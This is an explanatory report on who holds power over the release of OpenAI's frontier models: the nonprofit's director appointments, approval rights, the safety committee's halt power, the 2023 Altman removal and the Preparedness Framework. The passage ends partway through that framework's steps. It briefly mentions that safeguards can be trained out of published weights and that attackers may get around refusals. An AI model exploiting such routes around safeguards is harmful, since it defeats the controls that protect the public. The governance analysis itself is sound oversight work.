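# Who decides whether a frontier AI model is released or licensed, and whether a nonprofit can block it

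## What a deployment decision is and who can make one

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI all build or try to build such models, and they must decide whether to put each new one to use, and for whom. This is the deployment decision. At most companies, management makes this decision under a board of directors that answers to shareholders. At OpenAI, a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation also oversees OpenAI Group PBC, the for-profit company that builds and sells the models, and a committee of the nonprofit's board can halt a release.

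### What "release" covers

A model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run it. In most commercial deployments, the company keeps the weights on servers it controls, and customers send requests to those servers and receive answers without getting a copy of the model. "Release" can refer to several steps, which differ in who gets access and whether the company can revoke that access.

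| Step | Who gets what | Can the company undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Use inside the company | Staff and the company's own software run the model | Yes, though not the work the model has already done |
| Access for selected customers | Testers or clients whom the company picks use it, usually under contract | Yes, by closing accounts |
| Sale through an interface | Outside developers pay to send requests from their own products, through an application programming interface (API) | Yes, but customers' products may stop working |
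| General release | Anyone with an account can use it, for instance in a chatbot | Yes, at a cost in customers and reputation |
| Publication of the weights | Anyone can download, copy and alter the model | No |
| Licence to another organisation | A partner may use, host or sell the model without owning it | Only as far as the contract and the partner's copies allow |

A company cannot take back a model's weights once it has published them. It can delete its own copy but not the copies on other people's machines, and the people who hold those copies can train the safeguards out. A body with the power to stop a release can therefore use that power only before publication. If the model runs only on the company's own servers, the body can still prevent some harm by acting after release, although closing an account does not undo a fraud or a break-in the customer has already committed.

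Unlike a release, a licence can cover models that nobody has built yet. According to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, a news report on the October 2025 deal, the terms agreed that month extended Microsoft's access to OpenAI's models through 2032 and included any human-level system that OpenAI might create. Such a licence settles part of the deployment decision years ahead. A safety body that first reviews a model when it is ready may find that the company has already promised it to a licensee.

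Use inside the company is the step outsiders are least likely to notice. The California memorandum, the agreement of 27 October 2025 between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025), gives the nonprofit's safety committee oversight of "model development and deployment". The strongest measure it mentions is "halting the release of models or AI systems". No clause defines release, so it is unclear whether heavy internal use counts as one.

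### Four powers over a deployment

Any of these steps involves four powers. Somebody proposes the release, somebody approves it, somebody may be able to block it, and somebody can replace the people who do these things. Proposing a release includes choosing the date, the customers and the evidence that other people will see. In a small firm one founder may hold all four powers, which is perhaps why people don't usually distinguish them when they talk about "who decides".

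Different parties can hold different powers over a model's release, as in this invented example. A company called Larkfield AI has built a model called Heron. The chief executive proposes to sell access to Heron through an interface in March and to license the weights to a telephone operator. Larkfield's board must approve both plans, and it does. The charity that founded Larkfield has a safety committee that can stop any release, and an investment fund holds enough votes to choose Larkfield's directors.

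In February the committee reads test results which suggest that Heron can help a novice break into a bank's network, and it orders a halt. The board's approval does not lift the halt. But the committee cannot make Larkfield repair the model, release a safer one, or pay for more tests. It is less clear whether the committee can block the licence, because its rules mention only releases, and the lawyers start to argue over whether giving the weights to a single customer is one. The fund has no say over Heron, but it can replace Larkfield's directors with people who will send the committee as little information as the rules permit. It cannot dismiss the committee, whose members the charity appoints.

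The right to approve a release differs from the power to halt one in what happens when nobody acts. An approval right is a contractual right that makes an action depend on another body's consent, so the release can't go ahead until that body agrees. If the body only has the power to halt a release, the release goes ahead unless the body learns of it in time and is willing to intervene. The power to replace people is slower and less precise than either, but it extends to matters that a safety committee's rules don't mention, such as prices, partners and the choice of chief executive.

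### The legal terms

Under American corporate law, a corporation's board of directors has authority over its business, but in practice boards leave much of it to management. Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, write that a startup's board usually hires and fires senior managers, approves pay and budgets, and gives guidance on long-term decisions such as a sale of the company. Their list does not include product launches. Whether a model release goes to the board depends largely on the company's own rules.

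Directors owe fiduciary duties, which means the law requires them to act for someone else's benefit. The duty of loyalty forbids them to put their own interests first, and the duty of care requires them to inform themselves before they decide. Whose benefit they must serve depends on the kind of organisation.

Directors of an ordinary business corporation owe their duties to the corporation and its stockholders. A nonprofit corporation has no owners and may not pay out its surplus to insiders; it exists for the purpose stated in its founding certificate. The California Attorney General's memorandum accordingly states that the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit owe their duties to the nonprofit, its mission and its public beneficiaries. A nonprofit director who refused a profitable release because it endangered the mission would be fulfilling their legal duties.

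A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit corporation whose directors must also consider a stated public purpose. The Delaware statute, quoted in Frazier (2025), *Why OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development*, requires them to balance the stockholders' "pecuniary interests", the interests of people whom the corporation's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit in its certificate. According to the Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Delaware helped keep OpenAI from turning into a typical for-profit company*, directors are free to favour public goals even where this hurts sales or profits. However, they are not obliged to do so, and a board that honestly weighed the public benefit but chose profit would be hard to fault under the statute alone.

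OpenAI's terms depart from this balance on safety and security. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the commitments that Delaware's attorney general obtained before she issued her Statement of No Objection to the restructuring (the Delaware statement). One requires the company's directors to consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues. The directors therefore can't weigh profit on any safety issue they think a release raises, but they return to balancing if they see the release as only a commercial choice.

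A controlling shareholder has enough voting power to determine who sits on the board, and so can steer the company without managing it. Fan and Nguyen cite a Delaware case in which New Enterprise Associates, a venture capital firm, bought nearly 90% of one series of preferred stock (shares with extra rights) in a startup called ACT. Together with its other holdings, this gave the firm more than 65% of ACT's stock, and therefore control of the board. Control usually comes from buying a large stake, as it did here, but it doesn't have to. The nonprofit's ordinary stake in OpenAI would hardly give it control by itself, but the nonprofit also holds special shares, called Class N stock, which let it appoint the company's directors whatever the size of its ordinary stake.

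State law gives the attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, the job of enforcing the duties of a charity's directors. A charity has no stockholders who can vote or sue if they think directors have betrayed them, and the people it serves may be too many and too scattered to act. California's attorney general has primary responsibility for supervising charitable trusts and protecting charitable assets, including those of out-of-state nonprofits that do business there. In Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice.

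Mat Marshall, a spokesman for Delaware's attorney general, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that intervention at the level of a corporate charter, as the office did here, "does not happen often" and usually concerns nonprofit hospitals. The office supervises a charity's directors and assets, which is quite different from ruling on the launch of a model.

### OpenAI's structure

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit whose mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that is generally smarter than humans) benefits all of humanity. In 2019 its leaders concluded that donations could not pay for frontier models and set up a for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP, under the nonprofit's control. Investors could earn up to 100 times their original stake, and any profit above that was to go to the nonprofit. In September 2024 news broke that the chief executive, Sam Altman,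 planned to end the nonprofit's control. Delaware's attorney general opened a review on 9 October 2024, and on 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control. On 28 October 2025 OpenAI announced its present structure, which turned the for-profit arm into OpenAI Group PBC, removed the cap on investors' returns, and renamed the nonprofit the OpenAI Foundation.

OpenAI defended ending the profit cap by arguing that it made sense when one AGI effort seemed likely to dominate, but makes less sense when there are many. Critics worried instead that the mission would lose its priority over profit. The subsidiary's operating agreement, which Frazier reproduces, placed the mission above "any obligation to generate a profit", with no exception for particular kinds of decision. In May 2025, Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee, and his co-signatories warned the two attorneys general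 that a public benefit corporation might not have to put the mission first at all. The final terms partly addressed this concern by keeping the mission first on safety and security. On other matters, the company's directors have the ordinary balancing duty of a public benefit corporation, so the mission's priority is narrower on paper than it was in 2019.

The bodies now stand in this relation to one another:

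```
Attorneys general of California and Delaware
     |
     |  supervise the charity
     v
Board of the OpenAI Foundation -------------+
(the nonprofit)                             |
     |                                      |  forms from its members
     |  appoints and removes directors      v
     v                          Safety and Security Committee
Board of OpenAI Group PBC                   |
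(the company)                               |
     |                                      |
     |  hires and oversees                  |  may halt
     v                                      |
Chief executive and management              |
     |                                      |
     |  propose and carry out               |
     v                                      |
Release of a model <------------------------+
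```

OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone*, which announced the change, claimed "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry today". The diagram partly supports that claim, since few companies have a charity above the board and a safety committee outside management's control, but it does not show how many people sit on both boards. OpenAI's *Our structure* lists eight directors of the nonprofit, Altman and seven whom it describes as independent. At the restructuring, all but one were also to sit on the company's board. Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, attends that board only as an observer without a vote. The terms gave a second director one year, until late October 2026, to leave the company's board. Transformer called the two boards virtually identical and said the nonprofit's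 directors largely defer to Altman, but gave no examples of that deference. When the nonprofit's board reviews the company's conduct, most of its members are reviewing decisions that they made, or could have stopped, as company directors.

The diagram also omits the nonprofit's financial stake. When the restructuring closed, OpenAI put that stake at 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion, compared with roughly 27% for Microsoft and 47% for current and former employees and investors. The nonprofit also has a warrant, a right to receive more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), citing The New York Times, reports that a tax filing listed the nonprofit's equity at $140.2 billion at the end of 2025 and its rights to further shares at $26.8 billion. The nonprofit had about $14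 million on hand at the start of that year.

The nonprofit that may have to stop a lucrative OpenAI release is also among the largest beneficiaries of the company's success, since nearly all of its wealth consists of company shares and rights to more of them. Its directors can reply that the money pays for the mission. That is true, but it also gives them a respectable reason to let a doubtful release go ahead. A stock market listing could make this conflict of interest worse. *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026) reported in June that OpenAI had submitted a confidential draft of its listing papers but had made no final decision on timing. Buyers of ordinary shares could not appoint directors as long as the nonprofit kept its special stock, but they could sell, and a falling share price would shrink the nonprofit's endowment.

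The next questions are who holds each of the four powers at OpenAI and its competitors, and whether a nonprofit can use its powers against the commercial interest of the company it oversees.

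## Control by choosing the directors

In an ordinary corporation the stockholders elect the directors, usually with one vote per share. Under that rule the nonprofit would have had slightly fewer votes than Microsoft, and the employees and other investors together could have outvoted either. Instead, only the holder of Class N stock can appoint directors, and the nonprofit holds all of that stock.

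### Appointment, removal and six approvals

Paragraph 2 of the California Attorney General's memorandum gives the nonprofit's board the "sole power and authority" to appoint the company's directors. It also gives that board "the power and authority" to remove them, but does not call this power "sole", and others can remove directors too. According to the *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, an advocacy group that had campaigned against OpenAI's original plan, the company's shareholders can do so by a two-thirds vote, although shareholders other than the nonprofit may not remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

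A two-thirds vote to remove a director would be hard to win. If the threshold applies to all ordinary stock and the nonprofit votes its 26% against removal, about 90% of the other shares must support it, and Microsoft can block it alone by withholding its votes. If the vote succeeds, the nonprofit fills the empty seat, so investors can remove a director they consider too devoted to the mission but can't choose the replacement. Not For Private Gain still counts the shareholders' right as a weakness in the nonprofit's control, and a director who wants to keep the seat does have a reason to keep large investors content.

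The nonprofit's ordinary stake shrinks when the company sells new shares to others. SmartAsset's *OpenAI IPO Date* reports that OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion. In a second assessment, Not For Private Gain (2026) put the nonprofit's stake at close to $200 billion, or a little over 23% at that valuation. With a smaller stake, the nonprofit keeps its full power to appoint directors but is less able to defend them against a removal vote.

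Paragraph 7 of the memorandum adds a set of approval rights. As long as the nonprofit holds Class N stock, the company needs its prior written approval to do any of the following:

1. amend the company's Corporate Governance Guidelines;
2. amend Article III of its certificate of incorporation, which states the mission;
3. agree to or complete a "Deemed Liquidation Event" (in startup finance, usually a merger or sale that investors treat as the end of the company) or a sale of material assets of the company and its subsidiaries "taken as a whole";
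4. issue more Class N stock;
5. issue or create any other stock "entitled to vote on the election of directors", except that the company may authorise more Class B common stock and may issue it in acquisitions and similar deals;
6. change the certificate or the bylaws, by merger or otherwise, to the extent that the change would "disproportionately and adversely affect" the rights of the Class N holder.

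Items 4, 5 and 6 protect the appointment power. Without them, the company's directors could dilute Class N stock by issuing more of it to somebody else, or create a new class of voting shares. Items 1 and 2 protect the company's rules and its stated purpose. Item 3 is the only one that deals with the business, and lawyers could argue over whether a large enough licence counts as a sale of material assets.

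The list does not include launching a model, setting the annual budget, selling ordinary shares to investors or choosing the chief executive. The nonprofit influences the last three decisions almost entirely through the directors it chooses for the company's board.

### What the nonprofit kept and what it lost

Before October 2025, the nonprofit had what Not For Private Gain calls management-level control of the for-profit arm. Its own board could dismiss the chief executive or overrule a commercial plan without going through a second set of directors.

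In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end this arrangement. The new company would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business", and the nonprofit would hire its own staff for charitable projects in health care, education and science. OpenAI's investors had a strong interest in such a change. According to The Conversation's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely' from its mission*, OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in late 2024 on the condition that the money would become debt unless it converted to a more traditional for-profit business.

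The October 2025 terms fall between the old structure and the proposal. The table summarizes the comparison in Not For Private Gain's 2025 statement.

| | 2019 to 2025 | Proposal of December 2024 | Terms of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control over the business | Direct, at the level of management | None beyond a minority shareholder's votes | Appoints and can remove directors; approval right on safety and security |
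| Mission ahead of profit | On every decision | No | On safety and security only |
| Majority of independent directors | Yes | No requirement | Yes |
| Nonprofit governs AGI once it exists | Yes | No | No, apart from its general powers |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profit above the investors' caps | Roughly 9% to 19%, going by press reports | 26%, plus a warrant |

The nonprofit ended up with a larger stake but less authority. It is hard to judge how good a deal this was financially, because OpenAI has not disclosed the details of the old profit caps or the full terms of the warrant. The nonprofit's right to all profits above the caps might have been worth nothing, or it might have been worth more than the 26% stake if OpenAI became one of the most profitable companies in history.

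The nonprofit board has lost some of the authority it had in 2024, when it could have ordered the company to change direction. Now, except on safety and the six listed actions, it has to persuade the company's directors or replace them. Replacing people is an imprecise way to change a company's direction, and OpenAI's directors have removed a chief executive only once.

### The removal of Sam Altman in November 2023

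In November 2023 the nonprofit's board had six members. Three worked at OpenAI: chief executive Sam Altman; president Greg Brockman, who chaired the board; and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur.

On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders voted to dismiss Altman and remove Brockman as chair. Brockman resigned from the company the same day. Sutskever told Altman over a video call that he was fired and that an announcement was about to go out. This account comes from *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), a retelling by the Chinese business magazine 中国企业家杂志 of Karen Hao's book on OpenAI, which drew on more than 300 interviews. The board told the public that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it, but gave no example.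 It made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive, and two days later replaced her with Emmett Shear, a founder of the video site Twitch.

Microsoft had by then committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no seat or vote on the nonprofit's board. On Monday 20 November, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would join the company to lead a new AI research group. The same day, OpenAI's employees published a letter demanding that the directors resign and reinstate both men. They threatened to follow the two to Microsoft, which they said had promised all of them jobs. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed. Murati, who had earlier brought complaints about Altman's management to the board, was the first to sign, according to 中国企业家杂志, and Sutskever also signed.

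The board agreed to Altman's return on 21 November, four days after firing him. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, joined as chair, and the economist Larry Summers also joined.

Altman came back because the directors who had removed him agreed to it, and they also made room on the board for the new directors. No court suspended the board's decision in these four days, and no shareholder had the votes to reverse it. The nonprofit kept its formal control, but most of the people who had exercised it were gone within the week.

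One explanation is that employees and investors held the real power. A board has legal authority over a corporation's name, contracts and property, but it can't force employees to stay. Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computing power, already had a licence to its technology and was offering to hire its staff, so it could have rebuilt much of the company itself. The nonprofit would have kept full control only of what remained. If this explanation is right, better drafting of the nonprofit's powers would not have saved the board's decision and would not save a similar one in future.

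Others attribute the outcome to how the board acted. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) notes that the dynamics of the episode remain contested, though an independent review pointed to a breakdown in trust. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary of that review, the board acted within its discretion but hastily, without warning important stakeholders or giving Altman a chance to respond. *OpenAI Ouster About Governance, Not Bad Counsel, Pros Say* (Atkins, 2026) reports that in May 2026, witnesses at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's restructuring accused the board of following bad legal advice. The outside experts in that article thought poor governance was a more likely cause than poor lawyers. Under either explanation, the board might have kept enough of the staff if it had prepared its case, told Microsoft in advance and published its evidence.

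The conduct of Murati and Sutskever partly contradicts the second explanation. Both knew far more than the public about the complaints against Altman, and Sutskever had voted to dismiss him. A fuller statement from the board would have told them little, yet they still signed, presumably because they thought the company would fall apart without Altman, whatever the merits of the case against him. Most of the other signatories didn't have this knowledge. They had one vague sentence from the board and a job offer from Microsoft, so a proper explanation could well have changed some of their minds, though it is hard to say how many. The board's silence seems to have turned a serious revolt into a nearly unanimous one, but a better-prepared board would probably still have faced a dangerous few days.

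The November 2023 dispute was over the dismissal of a chief executive, and no model release depended on it, so it is weaker evidence of what would happen if a board refused to launch a model. A board that dismisses a popular chief executive needs hundreds of employees to keep working under someone they did not choose. If it only delays a product, employees keep their jobs and their boss, so they have less reason to revolt. Investors might still object if the delay were long and the product lucrative, using the same means they had in 2023.

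### Dismissing a chief executive today

OpenAI has since changed the procedure for dismissing its chief executive. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026), a trade newsletter's account of documents from the Musk trial, reports that bylaws adopted in October 2025 require a vote of two-thirds of the company's non-employee directors, where a simple majority of the nonprofit's board was previously enough. David Schizer, a Columbia law professor who testified as an expert for Musk, wrote the analysis. Musk's side had an interest in showing that the nonprofit had lost power, but the voting threshold is a matter of record.

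The new rule would not have prevented Altman's removal in 2023, because it counts only directors who are not employees, and all three of those then on the board voted against him. It would matter more if the board were divided. The present board is larger. OpenAI's published list and the 2026 appointments suggest that it consists of Altman and eight non-employees, so a two-thirds vote would require six of the eight.

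If five of the eight want Altman out and three want to keep him, the motion fails. But OpenAI states that the nonprofit can replace the company's directors at any time. If the nonprofit removes one of the three dissenters from the company's board and leaves the seat empty, five votes out of seven are enough. By the same count, the nonprofit's board has eleven members: the nine company directors and two others. The five need six votes there, assuming that a simple majority decides. Altman and the three dissenters are unlikely to help, so the five need at least one of the two directors who sit only on the nonprofit's board.

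The supermajority therefore makes a dismissal slower and more conspicuous, but not impossible. It also protects Altman from people other than the nonprofit. Mint's *Sam Altman’s side hustles blur the line* reports that some shareholders have privately questioned whether he should lead OpenAI as a listed company and have suggested Taylor, who chairs both boards, as a successor. Shareholders who wanted to replace Altman would face the same two-thirds rule and would lack the nonprofit's way around it.

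### Two boards with mostly the same members

If the count above is right, nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors would be voting on a colleague or on themselves whenever the nonprofit considered replacing a company director.

OpenAI defends the arrangement as a way "to avoid fragmented governance" and to let the mission and commercial success advance together. This argument has some merit, because a nonprofit board made up entirely of outsiders would depend on the company for nearly everything it knew, while directors who attend the company's meetings learn of a plan early enough to change it. Without such directors, the nonprofit would also struggle to judge a director's performance. As of September 2026 it had no chief executive of its own and had made its first full-time hires only in March, according to Not For Private Gain.

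Not For Private Gain's 2025 statement argues that the power to appoint and remove directors matters a great deal when the people who hold it are loyal only to the mission. It becomes "effectively meaningless" if the directors who sit on both boards come to be loyal primarily to the company, because they will never use it against themselves. The statement adds that even informed and conscientious directors acting in good faith would find it hard to keep the two roles separate.

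To address this difficulty, OpenAI's agreement with California requires directors who serve on both boards to attend an annual course on the duties they owe in each role, taught by the company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers. The course can usefully explain which duty applies in a given meeting, but it cannot give directors a reason to act against a company whose success they have spent years working for. It is also a little odd for an officer of the company to explain where the nonprofit's interests diverge from the company's.

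Taylor's evidence at the Musk trial suggests how he, as chair of both boards, sees the division of labour. A lawyer asked him whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research. Not For Private Gain quotes him as replying that the company is the part of OpenAI that "does AI research and ensures safety", and calling the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". The group complains that this description ignores the nonprofit's oversight role. Taylor may have left that role out because the question was about research staff, but the omission is still notable because the nonprofit's main legal function is to control the company.

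### Who counts as independent

The memorandum also requires a majority of the company's directors to be independent. An independent director cannot be an employee or member of management, and must have no relationship or interest that could compromise his or her judgement. The memorandum leaves this second condition to "the determination of the PBC Board", so the company's own directors decide which of them meet it.

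Altman is the only manager on the board, so the board easily passes the first part of the test. The second part is disputed. In July 2026 the OpenAI Foundation announced that David Vélez, founder and chief executive of the Latin American digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, chief executive of the financial company BNY, would join both boards. Both companies are customers that OpenAI features on its website. Not For Private Gain argues that a majority of the directors have such ties, either through companies that are significant customers or through holdings in the industry, and rates OpenAI's compliance with the requirement as potentially lacking.

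A bank that builds its services on OpenAI's models has good reason to want them reliable and secure, and might welcome a delay that made them so. But it also has reason to want early access, good prices and favorable treatment, so a director from such a company who votes to hold back a model may be delaying a product the company is waiting for. A director in this position isn't necessarily compromised, but the public can't tell because OpenAI has not published the standard its board applies or the details of its conflict of interest policy. It also has not confirmed who sits on the three committees (for audit and risk, pay, and nominations) that the memorandum reserves for independent directors.

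Altman's interests are larger and better known. He owns no direct equity in OpenAI, but he has invested in hundreds of startups, some of which have made lucrative deals with the company. Mint reports that he asked OpenAI to lead a funding round for Helion, a nuclear fusion company in which he is one of the largest investors, and to back the rocket maker Stoke Space. The directors who fired him in 2023 had worried about how little they knew about these investments. Their successors promised to deal with the problem, but Mint reports that it never went away. The company's board decides on such deals, and none of the nonprofit's six approval rights covers them.

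### The second director outside the company

The agreements with the two attorneys general slightly reduce the overlap between the boards by requiring a second director who, like Zico Kolter of the Safety and Security Committee, sits only on the nonprofit's board. OpenAI had a year to arrange this. Not For Private Gain observed that after ten months OpenAI had not named anyone, and that the two directors it had added since the agreements sat on both boards.

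In September 2026 the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation announced that it had appointed Paul Christiano to its board and its Safety and Security Committee. He attends the company's board meetings as a nonvoting observer. Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, from 2017 to 2021. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit laboratory. He also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will now stay out of all matters concerning OpenAI and all model evaluations.

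Christiano seems unlikely to have been chosen for his deference. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that he sees a meaningful risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI in the very near term, and that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. He added that by joining he was neither endorsing nor criticizing OpenAI's safety practices.

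Whether Christiano's appointment fulfils OpenAI's promise depends on which state's wording one uses. The Delaware Department of Justice described a commitment that within one year the nonprofit's board "will have at least two directors", including the committee's chair, who do not serve on the company's board. Kolter, the chair, and Christiano make two, so OpenAI has met this version of the promise.

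The wording of California's memorandum is narrower. Within one year, "at least one current [nonprofit] director (in addition to the [committee] Chair)" must serve only on the nonprofit's board. In an agreement dated 27 October 2025, "current" more naturally means a person who was already a director on that day, which Christiano was not. It could also mean a person who is a director when the year ends, in which case he would qualify. OpenAI's account of its structure supports the first reading. It says that all "current" directors apart from Kolter will serve on both boards and that a second director will "transition" to the nonprofit's board alone. That transition requires giving up a seat on the company's board, which Christiano never had.

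The year ended on 28 October 2026. OpenAI does not appear to have announced that any existing director had left the company's board by then, and neither attorney general appears to have said publicly whether Christiano's appointment is enough. The foundation's announcement mentions the commitments to both states in general terms but does not say that he fills the required seat.

On the stricter reading, OpenAI may have missed a deadline, though the practical loss would be small. The proportion of nonprofit directors who also sit on the company's board is almost the same as it would have been if one of them had left that board instead. With Christiano, it is nine of eleven; otherwise, it would have been eight of ten. As a newcomer, Christiano also has no past votes at the company to defend. Following the stricter reading would have given the nonprofit a second overseer with several years'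 knowledge of OpenAI's boardroom, and left one fewer person on both boards.

### A stock market listing

OpenAI's draft listing papers are confidential, so investors can't yet use them to see what would happen to Class N stock. SmartAsset, citing the Financial Times, reports that Altman has suggested a listing is unlikely before 2027.

A sale of ordinary shares would not by itself end the nonprofit's control. If the banks arranging the sale wanted public investors to elect some of the directors, the company would have to create stock with that right or amend its certificate. Either step would require the nonprofit's written consent under the fifth or sixth item on the list of approvals.

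Anthropic's listing on 19 November 2026 suggests that investors will buy shares on such terms. According to International Business Times' summary of the public filing, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, a special Class T stock lets an outside trust elect and remove a majority of the directors after the listing. (Anthropic's "Class N" shares, which are for business partners and generally carry no votes, are unrelated to OpenAI's Class N.) The arrangement only partly resembles OpenAI's, because Anthropic's founders keep 50.1% of the votes on most other matters.

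The listing could weaken the nonprofit's position indirectly. New shares would reduce its percentage of the ordinary stock, as would any shares it sold to pay for grants. Each reduction would make it slightly easier for the other shareholders to get the two-thirds vote needed to remove a director, but thousands of scattered public shareholders are harder to organise than a dozen large private ones. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm in its first annual report on the mission that the nonprofit's powers to appoint and remove directors, and the safety committee's contractual rights, will survive a listing.

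The nonprofit could also give up its Class N stock. The memorandum leaves the decision whether to do so, "if ever", to the nonprofit's board. The nonprofit has its sole power to appoint directors and all six approval rights only while it holds the stock, so one vote could end them all. The directors' duty is to the mission, so they would have to believe that giving up the stock served it. They might believe this if an investor offered a very large sum for the right to elect directors and they concluded that the money would do more good in medical research than the control was doing at OpenAI. The plan of December 2024 rested on a similar exchange, and investors in that year's funding round had already attached conditions about OpenAI's structure to their money.

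The memorandum requires the nonprofit to give California's attorney general at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control of the company, or to a charter amendment that would remove its sole right to appoint directors or materially reduce the rights of Class N stock. The clause does not explicitly mention the nonprofit simply surrendering its stock. That would very probably amount to a change of control, but the clause refers to the nonprofit "consenting", and a lawyer for OpenAI could argue that giving up one's own shares is a different act. Even where the clause applies, it does not let the attorney general veto the change.

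## The nonprofit committee's power to halt a release

The Safety and Security Committee would keep its formal powers if the nonprofit gave up its Class N stock, because the clauses on the committee in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) do not depend on that stock. But those clauses could become much weaker. The committee oversees the nonprofit "and its controlled affiliates", and a company whose directors someone else appoints might no longer count as a controlled affiliate.

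### Origin and legal basis

OpenAI's board formed the committee in May 2024, with Sam Altman among its members, to recommend changes to the company's safety practices. In September 2024 the board made it a permanent oversight committee under Zico Kolter, and Altman left it. The board did this through a unanimous written consent (a decision all directors sign without meeting) dated 15 September. OpenAI has not published the consent. It announced at the time that the committee would, "along with the full board", oversee model launches and could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

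The phrase "along with the full board" left it unclear whether the committee could delay a launch if the other directors objected. The memorandum drops the phrase and gives the authority to the committee alone. The Delaware Department of Justice does the same in its list of commitments, where it calls the committee "a critical decision maker" on safety and security.

The other directors still have some power over the committee, because a board can ordinarily change the authority of a committee it created. Most of them also sit on the company's board, and they might try to narrow the committee's authority if they thought a halt was a mistake. The nonprofit would have to give California's attorney general advance notice of any material change, though the memorandum sets no minimum notice period. Greatly reducing the committee's authority would also contradict the memorandum's statement that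 the committee "will continue to have" it.

The written consent binds only the nonprofit, and a committee of one corporation cannot ordinarily give orders to the managers of another. The memorandum therefore requires a contract in which the company accepts the committee's authority. OpenAI must promptly give the attorney general this contract and any material amendments, but it need not publish them. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI has disclosed nothing about the contractual right, including whether it is still in force.

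### Paragraphs 8 to 11

Under paragraph 8, the company's certificate of incorporation must require directors to "consider only the Mission" on safety and security issues, and they "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". The memorandum bases this rule on section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation law, which lets a certificate depart from the usual arrangement for managing a company. The rule is in Article III of the certificate, so the company can't remove it without the nonprofit's written approval.

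Because the nonprofit is itself a stockholder, paragraph 8, read literally, stops the company's directors from counting the growth of the nonprofit's endowment as a reason to release a model. But directors can still consider commercial effects that bear on the mission. Suppose a two-month delay would cost the company $3 billion in sales. A director could not oppose the delay to protect stockholders from the loss, but she could oppose it because she believes the money would pay for safety research, or because a less careful competitor would win the customers. An outsider would find it hard to tell which reason decided her vote. Not For Private Gain adds that the nonprofit's warrant, which depends on a steep rise in the share price, gives the nonprofit a reason to favour speed and might bias the committee's decisions about releases.

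Under paragraph 9, the committee is responsible for "overseeing and reviewing the safety and security processes and practices" for model development and deployment. It is also to have "an effective approval right" over the company's actions relating to safety and security.

Paragraph 10 gives the committee's chair, Kolter, "full observation rights" at meetings of the company's board and its committees. He receives everything the company regularly sends its directors, along with any additional information they get on safety and security. Paragraph 10 does not entitle him to information the directors don't receive, so if staff find a worrying test result and management does not report it to the company's board, he has no right under that paragraph to see it.

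Paragraph 13 obliges the company to give the nonprofit, free of charge, the staff, research and access to models that it reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what this requires, the nonprofit's board decides. The nonprofit could therefore ask for a dozen engineers to check the company's tests on the committee's behalf. As of September 2026, Not For Private Gain had found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. Without such staff, the committee's part-time members depend largely on material the company prepares.

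Under paragraph 11, the committee can "require mitigation measures", including a halt, even "where the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release". The company's management controls the policy that contains these thresholds and can raise them, but the committee does not have to accept a raised threshold as safe enough.

### One model's path to a decision

That policy is OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out how the company tests its models for the ability to cause severe harm. Version 2 dates from 15 April 2025, before the restructuring. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI said in August 2026 it was rewriting the document. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published that September, said the company was working on a framework to codify safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based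 arguments about the risks of a training run. Version 2 still appears to be the fullest public account of who decides on a release.

Astra, a model that OpenAI assessed in the summer of 2026, shows how the process works. Version 2 prescribes these steps:

1. OpenAI's staff run automated tests on the model before deployment. They use a version that almost never refuses a dangerous request, because a determined attacker might find a way around the refusals. Each test has a score, fixed in advance, that suggests the model may have reached a dangerous level of ability. The staff put the results into a Capabilities Report.
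2. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, reads the report and decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. It can ask for more evidence first, such as attacks by human experts or tests by an outside laboratory.
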